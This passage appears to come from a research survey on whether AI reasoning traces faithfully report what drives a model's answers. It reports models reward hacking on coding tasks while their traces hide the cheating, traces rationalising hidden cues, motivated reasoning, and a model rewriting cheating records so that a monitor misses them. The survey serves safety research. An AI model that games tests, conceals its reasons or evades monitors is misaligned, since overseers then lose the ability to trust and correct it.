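log p(output | its own trace) − log(average of p(output | trace) over all 16 traces)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.097, and the difference of the logarithms is 2.1. If the output is equally likely after all 16 traces, the difference is zero. A trace that argues for one answer before the model gives another should therefore score badly, and nobody has to label any response as cheating.

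With this reward added to the other two, the Python model unlearned its cheating, and the maths model never started to cheat. On both tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the researchers trained with true labels of which outputs cheated. The distinction between aligned and conflicting rewards helps explain why this worked. A model that cheats and writes an honest-looking trace can still get the monitor's reward, but it risks losing the reward for a trace that predicts its output.

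The results on Lean were weaker. Cheating became less common but did not disappear. When the monitor reward was in use, mutual information correlated strongly with the monitor's accuracy on Python (0.84 on average), somewhat on maths (0.48), and hardly at all on Lean (0.08). This is discouraging because Lean is the most realistic of the three tasks, since no program can reliably check its output with little compute.

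Models might also learn to earn the new reward by copying the answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training the larger GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, in some runs with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. With that prompt, 55.1 per cent of traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8 per cent with an ordinary prompt. A judge model labelled only about 1 per cent of the traces as deliberate attempts to exploit the grading.

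The researchers see no meaningful difference in mutual information between the prompts, since repeating an answer gains nothing when the other traces lead to the same answer. They seem to dismiss the difference a little too easily. The estimate was 0.039 after training on the task reward alone, 0.051 with the new reward, and 0.064 with the new reward and the hint. Adding the hint was associated with as large an increase as adding the new reward.

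This remedy would do little in the case of the student who suggests C. If the remark always makes the model answer C, C is equally likely after every trace, and the reward is zero whether or not the trace mentions the remark. If the remark only sometimes has this effect, a trace with four lines of chemistry in favour of C predicts the answer very well and earns full reward. The method rewards traces that fit the output, whether or not they mention what led the model to write them.

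Zhou and Tao report a more general problem with any grade of this kind. They based a penalty on the early-answering test, in which researchers cut off a trace and ask for the answer at once. They gave models short Python problems where cheating was possible from the first line, and penalised a model for settling on its final program earlier than in its other attempts at the same problem. One version of the penalty used cuts at five points in the trace, and another used a single cut. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model three times with each version.

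In all six runs, the typical response ended with the best possible score. The model still cheated in 88 to 94 per cent of its responses in three runs, and in 9 to 16 per cent in the other three. Within each version, the runs differed only in their random seed. A model that decided to cheat later in its trace could score as well as one that seldom cheated, so a developer could not tell them apart by score. The researchers detected the cheating by running the programs on tests that were not used in the reward. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the penalty works, but they show that a good score does not prove it worked.

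### Anthropic's accidental gradings

The models in these experiments were small, and the researchers had built the opportunities to cheat. Evidence about the largest commercial models comes mainly from mistakes in training. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to reasoning traces in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the reward models also received the traces. The error was confined to office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

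This had happened before. Redwood Research points to a separate error with Opus 4.6 that exposed traces to graders in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see traces from the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

The company's August 2026 risk report revised the estimates and added more models. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new figures, which give the share of episodes that exposed a trace and went into training:

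| Model | Episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7 |

The April figure for Mythos Preview may be higher because it counted all exposed episodes, including any that Anthropic did not train on. Anthropic admits that it believed several times that almost all the leaks were closed, then found more. According to a news item on Webull, the company regards the 2.7 per cent as a lower bound and wants new controls to bring the share below 0.1 per cent.

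Redwood Research thinks that a few hours' work, such as reading 100 random samples of what the graders received, could have caught the largest of these errors. If 8 per cent of samples contain a trace, the chance that 100 of them contain none is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The same check is much less useful against small leaks, since at 0.2 per cent it would find nothing 82 per cent of the time. Redwood also suggests altering the trace, leaving the rest of the response alone and seeing whether the reward changes, which a program can do on a large scale.

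### What the accidents can show

An accident of this kind can serve as a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets the treatment, only if there is a comparison group it didn't affect. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had the error, so neither can be that group. If the error made both models 10 points less likely to disclose a cue, from the same starting rate, they would score the same and a comparison would show no effect. If Mythos Preview scored lower, the cause might be something other than the error.

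The August figures help only slightly. Mythos Preview had about 25 times the exposure of Opus 4.6, so it may also have been less open. In Anthropic's tests on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate for transcripts with long reasoning traces rose from about 0 per cent in earlier models to about 3.8 per cent in Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its traces, and did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. According to thezvi, the company now believes that the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it sees no evidence of more unfaithful traces.

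That belief may be right, but the comparison does not establish it. Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6, with a wider gap between them than between earlier releases, and a more capable model might be better at concealing information even if graders had never seen its reasoning. Reassuringly, Anthropic also found that the model solved maths problems just as well when its reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase, so its traces probably don't depend on meanings hidden in the exact wording. But that test measured only maths performance, and a readable trace can still leave out an embarrassing reason.

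A reader of Redwood's post suggested a better test: comparing tasks within one model. Graders saw traces on office work but not on software engineering, so damage from the error might be worse on office work. But the two kinds of task could differ for other reasons, and habits learned on one might spread to the other. The cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the error and change nothing else, but that is very expensive for a model of this size.

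### OpenAI's accident and an outside review

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that graders had seen the reasoning traces of several GPT-5-series models during reinforcement learning. It found the problem by building a system that automatically detects grading of traces and running it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of responses. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of the report.

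OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Graders that saw the traces agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the same grader, given slightly different instructions and no traces, agreed with each other. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the measure unaffected. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces and checked whether particular features of them changed. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

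Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80 per cent of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The evidence makes a large, easily measured effect unlikely, but it does much less to rule out a small effect on something rare.

For example, suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in one of every 1,000 affected responses, and the grader marks it down only then. With 1.5 per cent of responses affected, this would happen in 15 of every million responses. (Redwood's post gives ten times that number, apparently by mistake.) The graders' average scores would hardly change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The loss would not show up in a general measure of monitorability, because the rest of the traces would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought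 this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of such goals, or of other worrying things, at perhaps 3 per cent.

The comparison of graders also has limited precision. If two graders without access to traces disagree 3 per cent of the time, it would be easy to miss that seeing the trace changes 1 per cent of verdicts. Even 1 per cent of a small share can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 1 per cent of 1.5 per cent is 1.5 billion tokens. That could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

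The deliberate experiments help with this question of scale, but only for the features they measured, such as how confident the traces sound. Training may remove rare admissions of bad motives faster or slower than it changes a model's tone. Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated on features closer to such admissions.

Even in the bad scenario, a monitor might remain useful, because the model's trace would probably still reveal attempts at harm that took some planning. But developers would lose early evidence of bad motives, which they might otherwise have noticed in harmless situations and investigated. They might also miss harmful acts that the model could carry out without writing about them.

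How convincing the report is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Readers who assume that OpenAI had good reasons for the claims it did not support will find the report reasonable, but the reviewer considers it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect the company of publishing only reassuring information. OpenAI did show Redwood a draft and add answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

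### Current policies

Anthropic's stated policy is not to train against reasoning traces, or against monitors that read a model's internal activations. Apart from the technical error, the company acknowledges one exception for Mythos Preview, where filters with access to traces selected some of the example responses used in training. It also does not train directly against its behavioural audits or the monitors it uses during reinforcement learning and deployment. When these find a problem, staff look for the underlying cause, build a separate test that reproduces the problem, and train on a third set of data that resembles neither. The monitors therefore don't contribute to the reward, but their findings still influence training through people's decisions.

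An experiment by Anthropic suggests why the separation is worthwhile. The company took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make the cheating harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough to count it as a severe problem. After up to 50 attempts, with the monitor's reasoning available between rounds, about 40 per cent of the kinds of cheating fell below that threshold. Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor. If it did, a model would get far more than 50 attempts during training.

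OpenAI also treats the grading of traces as a fault to remove, and uses its scanning system to find it. Redwood had praised the company for apparently avoiding such grading, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that it, too, had graded some traces by accident. DeepSeek, by contrast, deliberately let its harmlessness grader read R1's traces.

A ban on grading traces would not remove every pressure on them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reason less openly than OpenAI's, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He suspects that training on final outputs matters more, since the models do not sharply separate thinking from answering. Models can also inherit the effects of old grading from earlier models' transcripts, and repairing the reward code does not remove those effects. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models,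 which had learned from still earlier ones, back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased. Accidental grading, inherited habits, pressure on final outputs, and a growing ability to solve problems without writing out the steps could each cause such a decrease, so the decrease alone is not evidence for any one of them.

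## Training on answers alone

Graders' preference for convincing text can't be the only reason rationales become unfaithful. Outcome-based training comes close to testing this, because it mostly leaves the reasoning trace ungraded. In an encouraging early result, DeepSeek-R1, which got most of its reward for final answers, disclosed cues far more often than its ordinary counterpart. But ungraded traces also leave out much of what shaped the answer, and sometimes they leave out more as training goes on.

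### What a hard problem makes a model write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might contain what matters. The model may have a habit of reasoning in writing, or it may need the trace as working memory to solve the problem. Necessity is the more dependable reason because training can change a habit. They add that people can understand the trace by default, because the model's early training on human text leads it to use words much as people do. Even so, they admit that the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

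*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model can need its trace even if the trace doesn't mean what a reader thinks it means. The paper compares the model to a woman in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Her memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets she can read the board and add one word. She might do several calculations in her head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Her notes let her continue even if they don't explain to a reader what she did.

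The second example is a program that computes Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones, so it needs its stored list to reach 42, but the list doesn't show the rule that produced it. Another program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work equally well for the program but mislead anyone else who read it.

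This objection raises two concerns, that traces may contain a private code and that they may be incomplete. The first is weaker, at least for current models, because accuracy hardly changed when Lanham and colleagues, and later Anthropic, had traces reworded. Those results don't address the second. But Levy and colleagues go too far in treating it as settled that traces are not faithful explanations, because many traces in cue tests do report the cue. Yoav Goldberg, one of Levy's coauthors, and Jacovi had previously argued against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness.

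A reasoning trace can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer, as a recent experiment shows. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that traces omit influences mainly on easy questions, where the model has already reached its answer and the trace rationalises it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026) looked for omissions on harder questions. They gave patients' records to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. Their main measure included only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time when made to answer immediately.

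They then deleted one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled many traces with and without it. If p₁ is the share of right diagnoses with the item and p₀ the share without it, then the item must have influenced at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the right diagnoses, assuming that the model would not have reached them more often by other routes. With 60 per cent right with the item and 45 per cent without, for example, the minimum is a quarter. Sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the right diagnoses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" at least 24 per cent. The traces almost never used either as a reason. Merely repeating an item from the record did not count, because models often copy out the whole record before they start.

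Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account separately at the end and needed the trace for something else, such as interpreting laboratory values. They took traces written without the patient's sex and added it to the prompt only after the model had settled on an answer. The answer shifted by about 7 per cent as much as when the model had known the sex from the start. For the thyroxine field, the figure was 14 per cent. So these items affected the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote in the trace. The student's remark could work in the same way, by tilting the model towards chemistry that supports C.

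Graders probably did not cause this omission, because sex is a legitimate consideration in diagnosing thyroid disease and a rationale that cites it should score no worse. More likely, the patient's sex slightly changed many reasoning steps, none of which was about sex. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence appears reliably in a trace only when the model has to devote many consecutive steps to it. Their experiments covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so applying this explanation to the cases that worry developers most is still a guess.

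### How well models control their traces

Even if traces are incomplete, it would be reassuring to find that models cannot easily reshape them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of this on 13 reasoning models. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing benchmark questions with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent across leading models. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

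Larger models scored somewhat higher, and telling a model that someone was monitoring its trace also raised scores slightly. But scores fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more reinforcement learning. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost more than nine-tenths of its score during training on maths.

Compliance may decline with length partly because a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip. A model that breaks the instruction in one sentence out of a hundred would follow it throughout a 300-sentence trace only about 5 per cent of the time. Training a model only on maths may also make it worse at following instructions of every kind, so the Olmo result need not be specific to traces.

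Premise 3 of the argument is that a model can keep its answer while changing its rationale. These results make one version of that premise less likely, in which a model works out what its monitor is looking for and rewrites its reasoning to suit. They are much weaker evidence against the version in which training selects among traces the model already writes. If a model already leaves out the student's remark 70 per cent of the time, training can raise that figure to 99 per cent even if the model has no control over its trace. Omitting one remark is also easier than avoiding a word the problem depends on.

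OpenAI accepts that traces may not be informative even when control is low, because direct training pressure could still make them less useful. It also doesn't know why control is low or whether it will stay low. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

### A rise that levelled off

In 2025, Anthropic directly tested whether answer-only training makes models mention cues more often. Its researchers had noticed that traces that left out a cue seldom helped the model reach its answer. They reasoned that training on harder problems would teach a model to use its trace, which would make it more likely to mention the cue there. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and programming, and ran cue tests during training.

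Training on answers alone at first raised the acknowledgment rate, by 63 per cent of its starting value on one set of questions and by 41 per cent on another. The rate then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and much more training did not change it. Both starting rates must have been below 20 per cent, whichever gain belongs to which set.

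The rise is evidence that answer-only training can make traces more faithful, as one would expect if graders' preferences were suppressing disclosure. The plateau is evidence against the stronger claim that traces become faithful once graders stop scoring them. Most of the nondisclosure existed before this training and remained afterwards. Anthropic cautions that multiple-choice questions don't force a model to use its trace, so disclosure might be higher on tasks that do. But models tended to acknowledge the cue less often on harder questions, contrary to what one would expect from the necessity argument. Traces that omitted the cue were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

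In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time. In most test settings, it disclosed that it was using the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of its reasoning traces. When the hint pointed to fish as the answer to a question about what raises cancer risk, the model argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

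That reward did not favour leaving the hints unmentioned. Under the formula for training with a drift penalty, if two traces lead to the same rewarded answer, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Something else must explain why the rate of mentioning hints was as low as 2 per cent. Perhaps the model seldom mentioned these particular hints even before training, or perhaps a trace that argued for fish led to the rewarded answer more reliably than one that called fish a wrong answer with a hint attached.

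In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used answer-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much the answers relied on the traces. They ran the early-answering test at every token, compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full trace, and averaged the differences. They measured each difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. They also had GPT-4o-mini guess the answer from the trace, once with the question and once without. If the guesses agreed, the trace was clear enough to understand without the question.

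After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model relied less on its trace on 19 of the 40 tasks, and its traces became less clear on 17. Reliance and clarity both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations and used them. On matrix puzzles, its accuracy improved while its traces shrank to vague plans. Where the traces ended up unclear and the model relied little on them, training the same model to answer without a trace gave similar or better accuracy.

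Reliance on the written reasoning is only part of faithfulness, a limit that also applies to Lanham and colleagues' edits. Still, Yu and colleagues offer a good reason why training on answers alone can make reasoning either more or less faithful. If a model improves by working through a problem in writing, the text becomes part of the computation, but if it can learn to solve the problem internally, it no longer needs the text and gets the same reward whether the text is accurate, vague or wrong. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) similarly found that the reasoning of models that answer questions about images often became less faithful during training for accuracy, even without misleading captions in the prompt.

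### Arguing for a rewarded conclusion

A model can also learn to favor a particular conclusion. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five settings. One rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. The other four rewarded recommending a particular option, either in a choice between a safe and a risky option or in a choice between a payoff now and a larger one later, and a program checked which option the model recommended. Howe and Carroll report that nothing in the reward directly rewarded or penalized the reasoning trace.

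They then gave each trained model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour and told it to reason through them. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and found more ways to read them as allowing the trained behaviour. One model, trained to take the immediate payoff, was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit. It took the money now and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each reasoning trace from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully *motivated reasoning*, which works towards a conclusion fixed in advance). Ratings rose in all five settings. One of the researchers checked 50 traces and agreed with the model's rating to within one point on 46 of them.

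The traces also misled a weak monitor. Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama model whether each answer followed the principles, first without the trace and then with it. As training progressed, there were more violations that Llama caught from the answer alone but missed after reading the trace. When Gemini was the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Developers often monitor a large model with a much smaller one because it is cheaper, and that setup is closer to the Llama case.

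The experiment exaggerates the problem in some respects. The researchers prompted the model to state what it thought the right response was before it considered the principles, which invites rationalisation. When they removed that step, the models obeyed the principles more often and the trend was less smooth. All the training data rewarded the unwanted behaviour, which would be unusual in training a commercial model. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

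Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness because a trace could accurately record a biased train of thought. That is right in principle, but if faithfulness means reporting what produced the answer, most of these traces are probably unfaithful too. Two models with opposite training each cited their principles to justify doing what those principles forbade, so the training evidently determined their answers, not the cited principles. It is unclear whether a model can detect this influence. A preference trained into its weights may be no easier to report than the influence of the student's remark.

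### Penalties that spread to the trace

Most commercial models are trained with graders that score the final message, even when no grader sees the trace. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on puzzles while penalising only its final message. In the simplest puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in that message. In some runs the word disappeared from the trace as well.

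In a second task, the researchers set up the puzzle so that the model could solve it only by cheating with the program that checked its answers. A judge model read the explanations in the visible output and penalised any that mentioned reading the program. Such mentions became rarer in both the output and the trace, though the model went on cheating. The model passed 82.6 per cent of the time when trained with the penalty, compared with 93.8 per cent without it. After a run four times as long, the pass rate was 87 per cent and mentions of the program in the trace were even rarer.

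The researchers suggest two causes. One, which Korbak and colleagues had also pointed to, is that the same weights produce both the trace and the message. The other is that the message follows from the trace, so the message is less likely to mention something if the trace doesn't. To illustrate the second cause, suppose half of a model's traces mention the cheating. The message mentions it 80 per cent of the time after those traces and 10 per cent of the time after the others. If a mention in the message loses the model one point, training with a β of 0.5 reduces the share of traces that mention the cheating from 50 to about 25 per cent, although no grader has read any of the traces.

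Each cause points to a remedy. Using one model for the trace and another for the message removes the shared weights. When the researchers tried this on the detector puzzle, it sometimes preserved the word in the trace, but results varied a lot between runs. That is some evidence that the second cause matters too. For that one, they propose changing the training step, which in simplified form is

change = (task reward + penalty) × (push on the trace + push on the message)

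When multiplied out, this expression includes the term penalty × push on the trace. Without that term, the trace would be trained only on whether it helps solve the task.

Readers of the post pointed out that a 4-billion-parameter model may hardly distinguish between its trace and its message, and that the effect could be weaker in larger models with more training in reasoning. They added that the penalty on single words may have taught the model little more than to use a different word, as it mostly did in the cheating task. That task was also easy to cheat on, and the model could earn rewards only by cheating. However, two of the three penalties produced the effect at the first attempt, so the researchers did not have to search for it. The result also fits Ryan Greenblatt's guess that training on final outputs has made the traces of Anthropic's models less open.

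### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Spillover requires a grader that penalizes something in the visible text. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Tianyi Lorena Yan and John Hewitt of Columbia University trained pairs of models on identical prompts without such a penalty. One model in each pair got a reward that matched the request, and the other got a reward for something else. Both rewards depended only on the output. They repeated this for three tasks and three open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B.

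A monitor, GPT-5.6-luna, read the request and the trace but not the output. One score measured how well the monitor spotted cheating, and another measured how well it identified models trained on the wrong reward. The second score is the share of those models' traces that it flagged, multiplied by the share of the properly trained models' traces that it cleared. A perfect monitor gets 1, and one that guesses by coin toss gets 0.25.

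| Request | What earned the reward | Outputs that cheated (%) | Score for spotting cheating | Score for spotting the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding it | 100 | 0.08–0.31 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Compare two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93–100 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write correct code | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.01–0.26 |

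The highest score was 0.34. On average, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the outputs that cheated. A score below 0.25 means that the monitor missed nearly all the cheating, though it isn't worse than guessing, because the monitor also raised few false alarms. A stronger monitor did little better than a weaker one, and no better on the comparison task. Anwar and colleagues' monitor had also become less accurate on two tasks when training used only the task reward.

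The traces mostly discussed the request. In the first task, a model would reason about keeping to the word limit and then write up to three times that many words. In some of the programming runs, the trace shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". The request and the reward did not have to conflict for this to happen. When Yan and Hewitt deleted the word limit from the prompt, average scores stayed low or fell further.

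They also gave the traces to the original model, which had never learned to cheat, and had it write the output. Traces that listed many topics to cover led it to exceed the word limit about as often as traces that openly stated the rewarded goal. So the topic lists helped cause the long answers without mentioning length. This is a mild, readable example of what Levy and colleagues have in mind.

The behaviour was new, so training did not remove any earlier disclosure, and it would be wrong to say the model learned to hide it. A model rewarded for code that fails some tests may just have learned to write slightly careless code, in which case it has no plan to report.

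The remedy that Yan and Hewitt tried supports this reading. They had another model look at outputs and their rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. Then they repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts, and taught the model to write the resulting traces without it. The model now described what it was doing in those terms, and the monitor caught 85 per cent of the cheating, up from 18. However, the monitor also wrongly flagged more of the properly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

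### Explanations learned from people

In these experiments, much of the models' failure to mention what influenced their answers predates the training being tested. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for answers that a planted bias had influenced, and only one mentioned the bias. They attribute this first to the lack of any training reward for reporting reasons accurately, and also to the human explanations that models learn from.

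The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport what caused their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Similarly, a model may pick (A) because earlier answers were all (A), then explain its choice with facts about football. Explanations also tend to persuade instead of report, which fits Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's 2011 argument that human reasoning serves largely to convince others.

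Imitation can explain a low starting rate of disclosure, such as the rates below 20 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, but it can't easily explain a fall during later training. It also doesn't always reduce disclosure. Chua and Evans's Llama model disclosed more after learning to copy DeepSeek-R1, so the effect depends on whose explanations a model copies.

Turpin and colleagues also suspected that preference training makes explanations less faithful. But the two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, had both learned from human text and gone through preference training. The finding that only one explanation in 426 mentioned the bias in the prompt therefore can't show how much each kind of training contributed.

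### Which failures count as Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law applies to explanations only when the reward depends on how an explanation reads and a less accurate explanation scores higher. Of these failures, only spillover clearly meets both conditions. In that case, the researchers graded an explanation meant for the user and penalized honest ones, and the penalty also affected text that no grader saw.

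When the reward is misspecified, Goodhart's law applies to the answer rather than the rationale. Passing some tests is a bad proxy for correct code, and a model rewarded for passing them learns to do just that. Its trace doesn't reflect the change because nothing rewards it for doing so. Howe and Carroll's models are a similar case, but their traces became more misleading as well as less informative. The reward did not select the arguments in those traces for persuasiveness, though Llama's earlier preference training may have contributed to the models' skill at making them.

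An accurate trace earned no more reward than an inaccurate one that led to the same answer, both in Anthropic's plateau and in the case of the traces that Yu and colleagues' models stopped using. Neither case therefore involves a proxy for explanation quality. The missing reasons in the thyroid diagnoses don't look like Goodhart's law either, since the model would have faced no penalty for naming a patient's sex.

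This sorting can't be exact, because nearly all the models had already been through other training, and an effect of earlier preference training would look the same as an effect of imitation. Cue tests would come closer to separating these effects if they were run on copies, saved at successive points in training, of a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from predicting text to answer-only training.

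How developers can fix an unfaithful trace depends on the cause. Hiding the trace from graders prevents direct pressure on it, and separating it from the message may limit spillover from training on the message. If a faulty test has taught the model to cheat, the developer has to repair the test. But if a model leaves out an influence because it never learned to report it, removing grading pressure won't help, because that pressure didn't cause the omission.

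## Rewarding faithfulness directly

If models leave out an influence because nothing rewards them for reporting it, a developer could try rewarding them when they do. Researchers already have tests that score a rationale's faithfulness, and models can be trained to raise that score. A rationale that left out the student's remark would then get a lower reward than one that mentioned it.

Nobody can measure faithfulness itself. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth for a model's underlying reasoning, so every existing measure is a proxy. A rationale can score well on any of these measures and still misreport what produced the answer, so Goodhart's law applies to rewarding faithfulness scores too.

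The new proxy could still be much better than the old one. A reward model scores only text, whereas most tests of faithfulness compare a rationale with the behavior of the model that wrote it, such as how it answers a slightly different question, so good writing alone isn't enough to pass them.

### Training on predictions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a reward. Their method repeats the following steps for up to six rounds:

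1. They pair each question with an altered version. In the cue setting, the original contains a cue and the altered version does not. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.
2. The model in training answers both questions. It normally answers the original once in the cue setting and 16 times in the general one.
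3. Another model, the *simulator*, reads the original question, the reasoning trace, the answer and the altered question. It predicts the answer to the altered question, and the trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the trace, which shows whether the trace helped.
4. If no trace passes, the model rewrites its own. In the cue setting, the instructions tell it to state the cue's influence outright. It has ten attempts to produce a trace that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
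5. Training makes the traces that passed more probable and the ones that failed less probable.

For a passing response with probability p⁺ and a failing one with probability p⁻, the last step minimises

−R · log p⁺ − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p⁻)

apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped the simulator or misled it.

In the general setting, Hase and Potts keep only altered questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer. Otherwise the simulator could often succeed by giving its own answer and ignoring the trace.

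The altered version of the student's question leaves out the remark, and the model answers it B. Four lines of chemistry in favour of C would lead the simulator to predict C, so that trace fails. A trace that finds B more likely but defers to the student would pass. If the model would have answered C even without the remark, a trace that credits the remark also fails, because it leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. A simple bonus for mentioning cues would reward that false admission.

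The reward also neither encourages nor discourages following the cue. The model can keep deferring to professors as long as its traces show that it does, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' remedy discourages a model from relying on a forbidden cue.

### More disclosure, with gaps

In the cue setting, Hase and Potts score how well the simulator, acting as a monitor, detects the cue's influence:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers caught × share of other answers cleared)

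Training GPT-OSS-120B raised this score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the monitor caught 87 per cent of cue-driven answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The formula gives a gain of at least 57 points from these figures, so the paper probably averaged the two results differently. The monitor's score without the trace hardly changed, so the improvement came from the traces and not from different answers.

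In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and asks whether that was wrong, adding that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion, called the offence minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. The earlier trace also mentioned her opinion, contrary to what Hase and Potts say, but it did not indicate that the opinion had changed the answer.

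The rewriting instructions tell the model to admit the cue's influence, but two results suggest that it learned more than a stock confession. The rate of false alarms was low, and a model trained with rewriting scored 81 on six cues that Hase and Potts kept out of training. Reinforcement learning without rewriting levelled off at about 67. It also took more than ten hours to reach a score on the training cues that rewriting reached in two, and it lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words. Longer traces presumably passed more often, so training favoured length as well as disclosure.

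The improvement did not extend to cues *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one option as incorrect. For a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, the score rose from 34 to 72 on cues in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 on cues against one. The negative cues changed 18 per cent of answers and the positive ones 22 per cent, so weak influence does not explain the difference. All the questions had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The model had apparently learned to report a fairly narrow kind of influence. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' known trouble with negation.

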